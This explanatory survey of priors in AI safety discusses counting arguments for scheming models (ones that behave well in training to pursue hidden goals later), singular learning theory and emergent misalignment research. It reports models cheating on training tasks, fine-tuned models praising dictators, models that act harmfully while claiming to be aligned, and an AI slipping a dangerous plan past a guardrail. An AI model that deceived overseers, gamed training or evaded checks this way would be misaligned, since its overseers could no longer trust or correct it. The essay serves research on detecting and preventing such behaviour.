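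This would make a safety argument easier to build, because the designers would need only a true limit on what can happen rather than a true theory that gives the probability of harm. Suppose a robot's designers can establish that its arm always stops within a centimeter of its target, and they assume nothing about where people will stand beyond what is physically possible. If the chance of injury is at most 0.1% in every situation consistent with these assumptions, then the real chance is also at most 0.1%.

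This approach still requires realizability, but in a weaker form. The guarantee no longer holds if the arm can overshoot by two centimeters. If the designers widen the set to be safe, the worst case may become so bad that the robot can't do anything useful. An agent can also have low regret despite an early disaster. In Appel and Kosoy's model, a hypothesis allows the same set of outcomes for an action in every round, so the agent can recover from a bad round in the next. Their bounds don't cover mistakes that permanently remove good options.

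### The case for keeping one prior

Defenders of a single prior can answer Ellsberg that nothing distinguishes black from yellow, so a reasonable prior gives each color a probability of one third and makes an agent indifferent within each pair of bets. The common choices can also waste money. Holding the bets on "black" and on "red or yellow" together pays exactly $100 whatever color is drawn, and so does holding "red" and "black or yellow". A person who pays $10 to exchange "black" for "red", and another $10 to exchange "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", has spent $20 and gained nothing. An agent that judged both exchanges as one plan would refuse them, but it would then have to consider every bet together with all the others it might face.

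They also argue that sets of distributions add complexity to Bayesian reasoning for no compelling reason, since someone who can't name their prior may not have worked it out. Advocates of imprecise probability, the general approach of using sets of probabilities, reply with questions such as how likely it is that a superintelligence 1,000 years from now will have values close to ours. They doubt that any one number represents what a person knows about this. But a set needs boundaries, and a range of exactly 10% to 60% is no easier to defend than a single figure of 30%.

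The cost of caution is visible in the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, which Aryal and colleagues built. In their main experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a safe world that is all there is to it. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky, while the Bayesian agents have a prior on it. The table shows the results for Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the higher expected reward:

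| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its regret was about 100 times that of a well-informed Bayesian, because it kept choosing the worse arm to avoid a trap that was rarely there.

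The comparison depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior is. The reported regrets imply that in a risky world the trap had a 1% chance of springing on each pull, for an average loss of 10 per pull, while the better arm earned only 0.4 more per pull. A Bayesian that knew which arm was better would avoid it whenever its credence in a risky world was above 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent protects against the error of setting the probability of a risky world below 4% when it is really 99%. An unsure designer who chose a prior of 50% would get much the same protection from ordinary expected utility.

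In another of their tests, the infra-Bayesian agent keeps pulling the arm with the better guaranteed minimum even if the other arm repeatedly gives higher rewards. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct because an adversary might be making the other arm look attractive. That justifies caution when there may be an adversary, such as an AI trying to get a dangerous plan past a guardrail. In an ordinary setting, it means the agent fails to learn from the rewards it sees. The designers have to decide in advance when the agent should assume the worst case and when it should average over the possibilities, and they can get that decision as wrong as any prior.

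## The counting argument for scheming and the choice of prior

The choice of prior matters most when there is little evidence. This is the case for the question of whether training will produce a scheming model, which behaves well in training or tests in order to gain the chance to pursue other goals later. Good scores can't rule out a schemer, so some researchers start by counting possible goals. They argue that many goals would lead a capable model to scheme and only a few would lead it to behave well sincerely, so a well-behaved model has a substantial chance of being a schemer.

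### Counting goals

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) assumes that training has produced a model that pursues goals, understands that it is in training, and earns high reward. In his example, developers reward the model for collecting gold coins. The model might want gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. Or it might be a schemer, which wants something else and collects coins now so that it can gain power later, for instance by giving its developers no reason to change its goal.

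A model that isn't a schemer needs a goal closely tied to coins or reward, while a schemer's goal could involve paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else, as long as the goal is long-term and scheming is a good way to achieve it.

The strict version of the argument concludes that gradient descent will probably select a schemer, because more goals lead to scheming than don't. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, changes the network's parameters in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on some of the training data.

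Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict version of the counting argument, because it treats every goal as equally likely to emerge. He compares it to guessing where Bob ate dinner by counting restaurants in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob much prefers Mexican food, the ratio is weak evidence of where he went. Training might likewise favor one kind of model over another.

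Training might select a non-scheming goal even if scheming goals vastly outnumber the others. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one, but each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps would then be enough to overcome the majority, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. This calculation shows only that training could select a non-schemer, not that it would.

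Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to scheme while earning high reward, so scheming deserves substantial credence unless there is good reason to think training avoids it. This argument still depends on how many goals could lead to the behavior. A model could also behave well because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, but he gives that possibility little weight because it requires one very specific goal.

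He admits that this argument is unprincipled, but it accounts for a good part of his overall estimate. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, aware model that is somewhat better than humans and is trained with standard methods on long, varied tasks.

### The same argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always overfit, meaning that they fit their training data but fail on new data. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 training problems right. Practically all of these functions get most of the other problems wrong, yet networks trained on the 992 problems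 learn to solve new ones.

Neural networks can learn functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Their parameters were often close to those of networks that generalized well. Ordinary training could have found such networks, but it consistently found ones that generalized.

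This is a strong objection to treating all functions as equally likely. Belrose and Pope also reject the hazy argument, since there are "lots of ways" to overfit too. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

In an online reply, Carlsmith accepted that his reasoning would have given overfitting substantial credence before the evidence came in. He did not think this would have been unreasonable, or that we can learn much about schemers from the later evidence. Suppose Bob's city has a thousand cinemas, a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that Bob played golf. This shows that he likes golf, but it gives us little reason to doubt that he ate at one of the Chinese restaurants. To extend the lesson from overfitting to scheming, critics need to name a property that training favors and schemers lack. Generalizing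 well is not obviously one, since a schemer can pursue the same hidden goal on training data and on new data.

Belrose and Pope suggest two reasons training might disfavor scheming. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming needs. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. These arguments are better than the comparison with overfitting because they concern what training favors. But a model that reasons in writing before it answers can carry out a long chain of steps, and any capable language model must already react sharply to small changes in its input, such as adding the word "not".

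Other defenders of the counting argument say that Belrose and Pope should have counted networks instead of functions. Many networks can compute the same function, and more networks compute a given simple function than a given complex one, so counting networks would favor simple functions that generalize. The universal prior favors short programs for a similar reason, since a random string of bits is more likely to begin with a given short program than with a given long one.

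This repairs the argument about overfitting but also changes the argument about scheming. A critic in the online discussion of the essay asked what counting adds once simplicity determines the weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but a guess near 60% is very probably right. Defenders answered that they still have to add up the weights, and that under any reasonable weighting most of the total goes to goals that people would not want. That claim about the weighting needs support from evidence about training.

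### Equal probabilities for what?

The strict argument relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor any of them. But there is usually more than one way to list the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, illustrates this with a paradox named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle, meaning a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle.

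| What is equally likely | When the chord is longer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every position for each endpoint | With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other falls on the opposite third of the circle | 1/3 |
| Every distance from the center, up to the radius | The distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
| Every midpoint inside the circle | The midpoint falls inside a circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

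Each method spreads probability evenly over something, and none is wrong. The question has no answer until somebody says how the chord is drawn.

Scheming raises the same problem. A uniform prior over individual goals makes a schemer almost certain. A uniform prior over Carlsmith's four kinds of model gives schemers a probability of 1/4, and one over "schemer" and "not a schemer" gives them 1/2. (His own estimate of 25% doesn't come from this calculation.)

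Belrose and Pope consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's way of choosing between such lists, which is to apply indifference only to whatever explains everything else. If a model had a separate component that stored its goal and drove all its behavior, this rule might justify a uniform prior over that component's contents. They doubt that training would produce such a component, because a model that could pursue any goal equally well would have to keep a lot of knowledge useless for its actual task. They see talk of an AI's goals as mostly a way of describing patterns in its behavior.

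They also doubt that an internal objective would lead to scheming. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes surgical plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more search, the system might recommend cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating, because that plan happens to score very well. It would have no particular tendency to blackmail the hospital into canceling surgery. The example shows that a system can search hard for a high score without scheming. It is less relevant to a model that forms long-term plans, as people do when they buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there. Carlsmith assumes a model of this kind in his argument.

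The 2026 post doesn't reject counting altogether, but argues that it becomes weaker evidence the further the list of possibilities is from how AI is trained. One critic replied that the choice of list hardly matters, because friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any list that wasn't designed to favor them. The author called this reply a counting argument about counting arguments.

The critic then proposed a concrete list of every possible setting of the parameters in one enormous network. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, and only a tiny fraction of those would be friendly. The author accepted this as a reasonable starting point but compared it to listing every DNA sequence that produces an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. By the same reasoning, hardly any of those organisms would have legs. Evolution still produced many that do, because it selects for useful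 traits such as legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to create a training process that favors friendliness in the same way.

The initial count may settle little, because the critic's own estimate depends almost entirely on what he thinks training does. Purely for illustration, he put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in 10^9999. He then raised it to about 20% for a model that has learned from human text, and to perhaps 50% after further training.

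In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares arguments that AI will almost certainly kill everyone to the creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. The creationist calculates the chance of assembling a protein in a single random draw, but evolution modifies proteins that already work. The proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% alike, so evolution could turn one into the other through small changes. Similarly, AI developers start from existing models and human data, so they don't draw minds at random.

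The comparison works well against the claim that a good outcome is astronomically unlikely, but less well against the hazy argument for scheming. Human text contains much deception, and people often hide their motives in job interviews and election campaigns, so a schemer need not differ much from the models developers already have.

### Does gradient descent sample like a Bayesian?

If counting goals depends on an arbitrary list, the natural alternative is to measure the prior that training imposes. A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether this bias comes from gradient descent or is already present in the network before training.

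The prior probability of a function is the share of random parameter settings that make the network compute it. Discarding every setting that makes a mistake on the training data leaves a Bayesian posterior, in which a function's probability is its share of the remaining settings. The question is whether gradient descent finds each function about as often as its posterior probability implies.

In the main experiment, a network learned to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even. The team trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, each time from new random parameters, and stopped each run once the network classified all of them correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 new images. Two networks counted as having learned the same function if all 100 answers matched, so there were 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. To estimate the posterior, the team drew a million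 samples from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that matches an infinitely wide random network exactly.

The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. Each one's probabilities under the two methods usually differed by less than a factor of ten, while a typical function had a probability of around 10^−30. The average error on new images was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other types of network, on clothing photographs and film reviews, and with several variants of gradient descent.

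The count of overfitting functions was misleading because random parameters are already far more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones, and training largely preserves this bias.

The agreement was much weaker when the team replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The average error was then 13.4% for gradient descent and 5.8% for the Bayesian samples. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the probability under gradient descent. Gradient descent therefore resembled Bayesian sampling most closely when the prior strongly favored a few functions. If the prior does not clearly favor either honest models or schemers, other features of training might determine which one it produces.

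The experiment also can't distinguish a schemer from an honest model, because it identifies functions by their answers on ordinary test data, where both would give the same answers. To tell them apart, researchers would need inputs on which the schemer stops behaving well. A million training runs also couldn't directly measure the probability of a function that turns up once in a billion runs. Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture that gradient descent follows the Bayesian pattern for such rare functions.

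There is a theoretical reason to expect the resemblance. Gradient descent estimates each step from a small batch of examples, which adds random noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that if this noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, gradient descent would follow an equation that statisticians use to draw samples from a posterior. Real training noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so this doesn't prove that gradient descent is the same as sampling from a posterior.

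### Fit against complexity

The posterior doesn't simply favor whichever solution fits the data best. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how it trades fit against complexity in models such as neural networks, where many parameter settings can produce the same behavior. For a large number of examples n, *Programs as Singularities* (2025) gives the main terms of Watanabe's formula as:

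F = n × L + λ × log n

L is the average loss (error) per example at the best setting in a region of parameter space, log is the natural logarithm, and λ (lambda) is the learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. F is the free energy. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest F is the most probable.

The term λ log n comes from the number of nearby settings that fit almost as well as the best one. After n examples, a setting has lost most of its posterior weight if its average loss is more than about 1/n above the best in the region. Suppose a single parameter w has its best value at 0. If the extra loss is w², only values within about 1/√n of zero keep much of their weight, which means within 0.001 for a million examples. If the extra loss is w⁴, the range extends to about 0.032, so the flatter solution keeps about 32 times as much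 weight. The range shrinks as n^(−1/2) for w² and n^(−1/4) for w⁴, so λ is 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. Minus the logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ log n.

If the loss rises like w² in every direction, λ is half the number of parameters. λ is lower if some changes to the parameters have no effect on the loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that simplicity in this theory therefore means a smaller λ, not fewer parameters.

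Suppose two solutions fit a million examples equally well, but their values of λ differ by 10. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the simpler solution has an advantage of 138 nats. Each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so the odds favor the simpler solution by about 10^60 to 1. But the more complex solution cancels this advantage if its loss is lower by 138 divided by a million, or about 0.00014 per example.

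With more data, the fit matters more, because n grows much faster than log n. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) uses the formula to show when the posterior switches from a simple solution to a more accurate one. If the accurate solution lowers the loss by 0.001 per example but has a λ that is higher by 10, the posterior favors the simple solution up to about 117,000 examples and the accurate one after that.

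The question about scheming is then better posed as whether schemers have a higher or lower λ than honest models. *Patterning* (2026) notes that when a schemer and an honest model perform equally well in training, and so have the same L, the posterior favors the one with the lower λ. Suppose scheming goals outnumber honest ones by 2^100 to 1. With a million examples, a λ higher by 5 for every scheming solution would roughly cancel that advantage, while a λ lower by 5 would roughly double it in log-odds.

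The theory doesn't determine which kind of model has the lower λ. If a schemer would behave the same in training whether it wanted paperclips or staples, the parameters that encode its goal could vary without affecting the loss, which would tend to lower λ. This is the counting argument with volumes of parameter space in place of a list of goals. But the schemer also needs machinery to reason from its goal to good behavior and to judge when to stop behaving well. To the extent that its training behavior depends on this machinery, the loss constrains the machinery's parameters, which would tend to raise λ.

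The extra reasoning may also affect the fit. Carlsmith estimates that a schemer might use at least ten of a model's 10,000 sequential steps to decide to behave well, or 0.1% of its computation. He compares this with the parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. If a trillion-parameter model uses 1% of its parameters to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up a millionth of the model. A schemer also needs those concepts to understand its training, so it would save even less. He concludes that the disadvantages of scheming probably outweigh the benefits of a simpler goal.

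The two percentages don't translate directly into L and λ, and a model that could reason about its goal in parallel with its task might lose very little. But even a small increase in loss could be decisive. If scheming raised the loss by 0.0002 per example, the schemer would lose 200 nats over a million examples, more than the 138 it would gain from a λ lower by 10.

A goal that takes few words to describe need not have a low learning coefficient (λ) either. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) treats description length and λ as two separate notions of simplicity. "Make paperclips" is a short instruction, but λ depends on how a particular network carries it out. Anyone who argues that schemers are simpler because their goals are shorter therefore also needs to show that shorter goals lead to lower λ.

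Researchers can estimate λ near a trained network by sampling parameters around it, so they could deliberately train a schemer and compare its λ with that of an honest network that has the same loss. Even a clear difference would leave one gap in the argument. *Math for AI safety* points out that the theory applies exactly to Bayesian learning but not directly to gradient descent.

### Evidence about the goals of trained agents

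Some experiments do look at which goals agents acquire. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites a study in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin to random positions in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix this, even though countless other goals would still have fitted the training data.

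*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) offers a theory that could explain such results. It extends singular learning theory to agents that learn from reward, replacing the loss with regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible reward. The theory predicts that learning moves from simple policies with high regret to more complex ones with low regret, and the paper reports experiments that support this. Learning can therefore favor a simpler policy over a better one until there is enough data to justify the added complexity.

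Suppose that going right reduces an agent's reward by 0.5 in each episode where the coin has moved, and that the coin moves in 2% of episodes. The average reduction is then 0.01 per episode. If coin-seeking has a λ 10 higher than going right, the posterior switches to coin-seeking after about 9,100 episodes. If the coin never moves, both policies earn the same reward, and going right, the simpler policy, keeps its advantage however long training lasts.

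These results are good news for developers who worry about an agent learning the wrong goal by accident, since even a few varied examples can reduce the reward that such an agent earns. They bear much less on scheming, because the agents in the coin game lacked any awareness that they were in training. A capable schemer would collect the coin wherever the developers put it, so moving the coin would not reduce its reward. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* also leaves open how closely gradient descent follows the Bayesian posterior, so even a reliable estimate of λ for both kinds of agent would not give the probability that training produces a schemer.

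## Language models as Bayesian predictors of text and character

Arguments that count goals or measure simplicity leave out what a language model has already learned. Before developers train a model to be an assistant, they train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of human text, which is called pre-training. Some researchers think this gives the model a prior over the people and characters in the text, and that later training updates the prior roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. If so, the chance of getting a malicious assistant depends on how well a malicious character explains the training examples.

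### Predicting a word by inferring its source

The next word of a text depends on facts that the text may never state, such as what kind of document it is and who wrote it. Suppose a page is equally likely to come from a cookbook or a chemistry paper, and the word "solution" is 20 times as common in chemistry papers. Once that word appears, the odds are 20 to 1 in favor of a chemistry paper. A good forecast of the next word then averages the forecasts for the two sources, with weights of 20/21 and 1/21. In general:

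P(next word | text) = sum over sources s of P(next word | s, text) × P(s | text)

The last term is a posterior distribution over sources. A model that predicts text well has to produce probabilities close to this sum, though it need not compute the sum to get them.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to explain how a model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 tends to continue with "Polish". The paper proposes that pre-training taught the model to infer what kind of document a text comes from, and these examples suggest biographies, where a nationality often follows a name.

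The prompt also contains misleading evidence, because no real biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that a model that predicts its pre-training text perfectly still reaches the lowest possible error rate as the number of examples grows. The main condition is that each example provides more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural joins between examples provide against it. The proof also assumes realizability, meaning that the pre-training text covers the concept.

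They tested the theory by pre-training networks on 1,000 documents in an artificial language built from five hidden concepts. With a vocabulary of 50 symbols and 64 examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 60% for a network with 4 layers to 85% for one with 16. The networks could not learn from examples if all the pre-training documents came from one concept, which left nothing to infer, or if the prompt used a new concept, which violated realizability.

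Two results fit the theory less well. Networks with 12 and 16 layers predicted the pre-training text equally well, yet the 16-layer network learned better from examples. Reordering the same four examples also shifted accuracy by 10 to 40%, whereas a Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would ignore their order.

### Belief states inside a transformer

Correct answers don't reveal whether a network keeps track of the hidden source. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this inside small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They illustrate the theory with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit forever. An observer who knows the pattern but not the current position should update like this:

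| Seen so far | Credence that the fixed 0 is next | Credence that the fixed 1 is next | Credence that the random bit is next | Chance of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these rows give the same forecast for the next bit but different forecasts for the bits after it. If a network tracks its position as a Bayesian would, it should therefore distinguish the three internally, even though it is trained only to predict the next bit.

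The main experiment used data from a process with three hidden states, for which the possible credences form an intricate fractal inside a triangle. For each input, the team recorded the 64 numbers computed by the trained network's final layer and treated them as a point in 64-dimensional space. They found a plane on which the projected points closely reproduced the fractal. The fit held on data they had not used to find the plane, and disappeared when they shuffled which credences went with which inputs.

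For this process, the forecasts for the next symbol have much the same geometry as the credences, so the network might have stored only forecasts. A harder test used a process with 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same forecast. Distances between the network's internal states tracked distances between Bayesian credences (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between forecasts (R² = 0.31). This is good evidence that next-word training can produce something like a posterior. But the researchers knew every hidden state in these processes, and nobody can list the hidden states behind human writing.

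### Do large models update as Bayes' theorem requires?

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) tested models that had only been pre-trained. In one case, the researchers measured the probabilities a model gave to Shakespeare and Jane Austen as a speaker's favorite author, before and after the speaker mentioned preferring "social observers". They also measured the probability the model gave that remark for each favorite author. Bayes' theorem requires the log-odds between the two authors to change by the logarithm of the remark's likelihood ratio.

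Across 6,460 such cases, the correlation between the required and the actual change was 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen model with 15 billion parameters. Larger models were generally more consistent, but all of them updated too little. For the Qwen model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 100 multiplied them by about 9 on average. Some of this shortfall may be an artifact of noise in the measured likelihood ratios, which would make the updates look too small.

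Models can also update too much. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was given 25 facts for and 25 against a hypothesis it strongly believed. The model's credence fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior, while a formal Bayesian update gave 0.74.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' theorem when they answer without reasoning first. In part of the test, models had to choose experiments in an invented world of protein types and update their credences after each result. Models that reasoned before answering calculated the correct posterior exactly and stayed consistent over ten or more results. When they could run code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

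These results are encouraging for anyone who wants AI systems to weigh scientific evidence. They reveal little about whether next-word prediction is itself Bayesian, because a model that writes out Bayes' theorem and applies it is following an explicit procedure. The claim about characters concerns updating that happens without any stated calculation.

### Assistants as characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a view that several earlier writers had proposed. On this view, a model must learn to simulate the people in stories, speeches and forum arguments in order to predict those texts. Training it as an assistant then selects and refines one character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request, and expect the Assistant to become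 more like that character.

In the strictest version of this view, further training is Bayesian conditionalization. The model assigns probabilities to possible characters, and each training example raises the probability of the characters likely to produce it and lowers the probability of the rest. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat stronger than the evidence supports.

Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Nadaf writes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that such a model will praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues judged 20% of the model's answers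 to eight selected questions to be misaligned, and 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

### The odds of a malicious character

Suppose the prior odds are a million to one against the Assistant being malicious, and each insecure answer is ten times as likely from a malicious character as from a well-meaning one. Six such answers multiply the odds of malice by a million, which makes the two characters equally likely. If the user asks for insecure code for teaching, a well-meaning character would write it too. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and six examples hardly change the odds.

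With 6,000 independent examples, however, a ratio of only 1.0023 would bring the odds to even, and a ratio of 10 would make malice practically certain. Yet even on the selected questions, four fifths of the answers were not misaligned. A malicious character might often answer politely, and thousands of similar examples are far from independent, so the calculation explains the direction of the effect but can't predict its size.

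Carelessness would also explain insecure code. Suppose a careless character is initially 1,000 times as probable as a malicious one, and both are equally likely to write the insecure answers. Carelessness then remains 1,000 times as probable as malice, however many examples there are. The Bayesian account therefore needs some feature of the data that favors malice over carelessness, such as flaws too regular to be accidents.

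In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car repair. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment, while obviously wrong advice produced more satirical answers. This is what one would expect if obviously wrong advice is evidence that the writer is joking and subtly wrong advice is evidence that the writer means harm.

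The team at OpenAI also looked for the characters inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features people can interpret, to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", controlled misalignment most strongly. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and reducing it made the misaligned versions behave better. In ordinary text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

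Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. They traced the features to web stories about villains and domination, although fine-tuning on those texts did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Increasing a single feature, an intervention known as steering, made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model that treats both steering and learning from a prompt as changes in the language model's credences over hidden concepts.

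### Inoculation prompting

If fine-tuning works by providing evidence about a character, developers should be able to change its effect by changing what the examples imply. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this by training with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, then removing the instruction before testing. They trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals.

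The same method worked against emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment from insecure code and two other datasets. On the Bayesian reading, the instruction already explains the bad code, so the code is not evidence about the Assistant's character when the instruction is absent. A similar-looking prompt that was about writing code but didn't mention errors had no such effect.

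An instruction's effect depends on what the model has learned to expect from it. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals with the instruction "You are Bob". This instruction worked about as well as mentioning Spanish outright. The effect was weaker in a matching test with Alice, a character who writes in capitals.

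A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, reports that researchers can partly predict the effect in advance. Prompts that bring out a behavior more strongly before training tend to be better at preventing the model from learning it, though some prompts overshoot. Advance predictions matter because the Bayesian account is easy to fit to results afterwards. For example, one of Tan and colleagues' datasets contained only odd tastes, such as a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too caused emergent misalignment. A defender of the account can say that characters with odd tastes are more often malicious in stories, but few would have predicted the result from that.

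### Accounts that need no Bayesian reading

Tan and colleagues explain inoculation by how poorly the network predicts the training examples, since training changes a network more when its predictions are worse. An instruction that makes the network expect insecure code therefore reduces how much training changes it, whatever the code implies about anyone's intentions. This account and the Bayesian one explain the results with Bob and with the irrelevant prompt equally well.

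An experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic distinguishes the two explanations better. They found emergent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts that the misalignment disappeared when the models also trained on documents that broke the association between cheating and bad behavior. The documents changed what cheating implied, and surprise alone can't easily explain their effect unless they also made the cheating more expected.

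Another rival to the Bayesian account is what Nadaf calls the accumulation account, in which training adjusts whatever parameters help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behavior. The Bayesian account predicts that the link between tasks exists before fine-tuning. It also predicts that bad examples from several fields will cause more misalignment than the same number from one field, because they rule out a character who is bad in only one field.

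Nadaf tested these predictions on an openly available model with 14 billion parameters. The model processed the same text twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and the differences in its activity shared a pattern across four unrelated fields. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern left them at 27.5%. Adding the pattern to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, so the link between the pattern and misalignment existed before fine-tuning. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent any reckless character.

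The other results are mixed:

- Spreading bad examples over four fields had a small extra effect on the probabilities the model gave to harmful answers, but no reliable effect on the answers it wrote.
- The first step of training pushed the model towards harmful answers slightly more for insecure code than for the same code presented as teaching material. Ordinary chat pushed it further than either, though it is hardly evidence of malice.
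- After full training, the models that learned from teaching material gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on plain insecure code, at 4.5–8.0% against 1.8–5.2%. Nadaf therefore did not reproduce Betley's control at this scale.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This shows that the model's state before fine-tuning matters, as any account that relies on existing links would predict.

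The strict claim that fine-tuning is conditionalization faces more serious problems. Wang and colleagues found that training on 120 secure answers reversed the misalignment caused by training on 6,000 insecure ones. If all the answers came from one unchanging character and counted about equally as evidence, the 120 could not outweigh the 6,000. The order of such examples makes no difference to conditionalization, but under gradient descent recent examples can undo the effect of earlier ones.

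Fine-tuning may also damage the characters a model can play. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data play different characters with less nuance, whereas conditionalization would only change how probable each character is. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes some fine-tuned models that act harmfully but call themselves aligned. Either a deceptive character or the lack of a consistent character could explain this.

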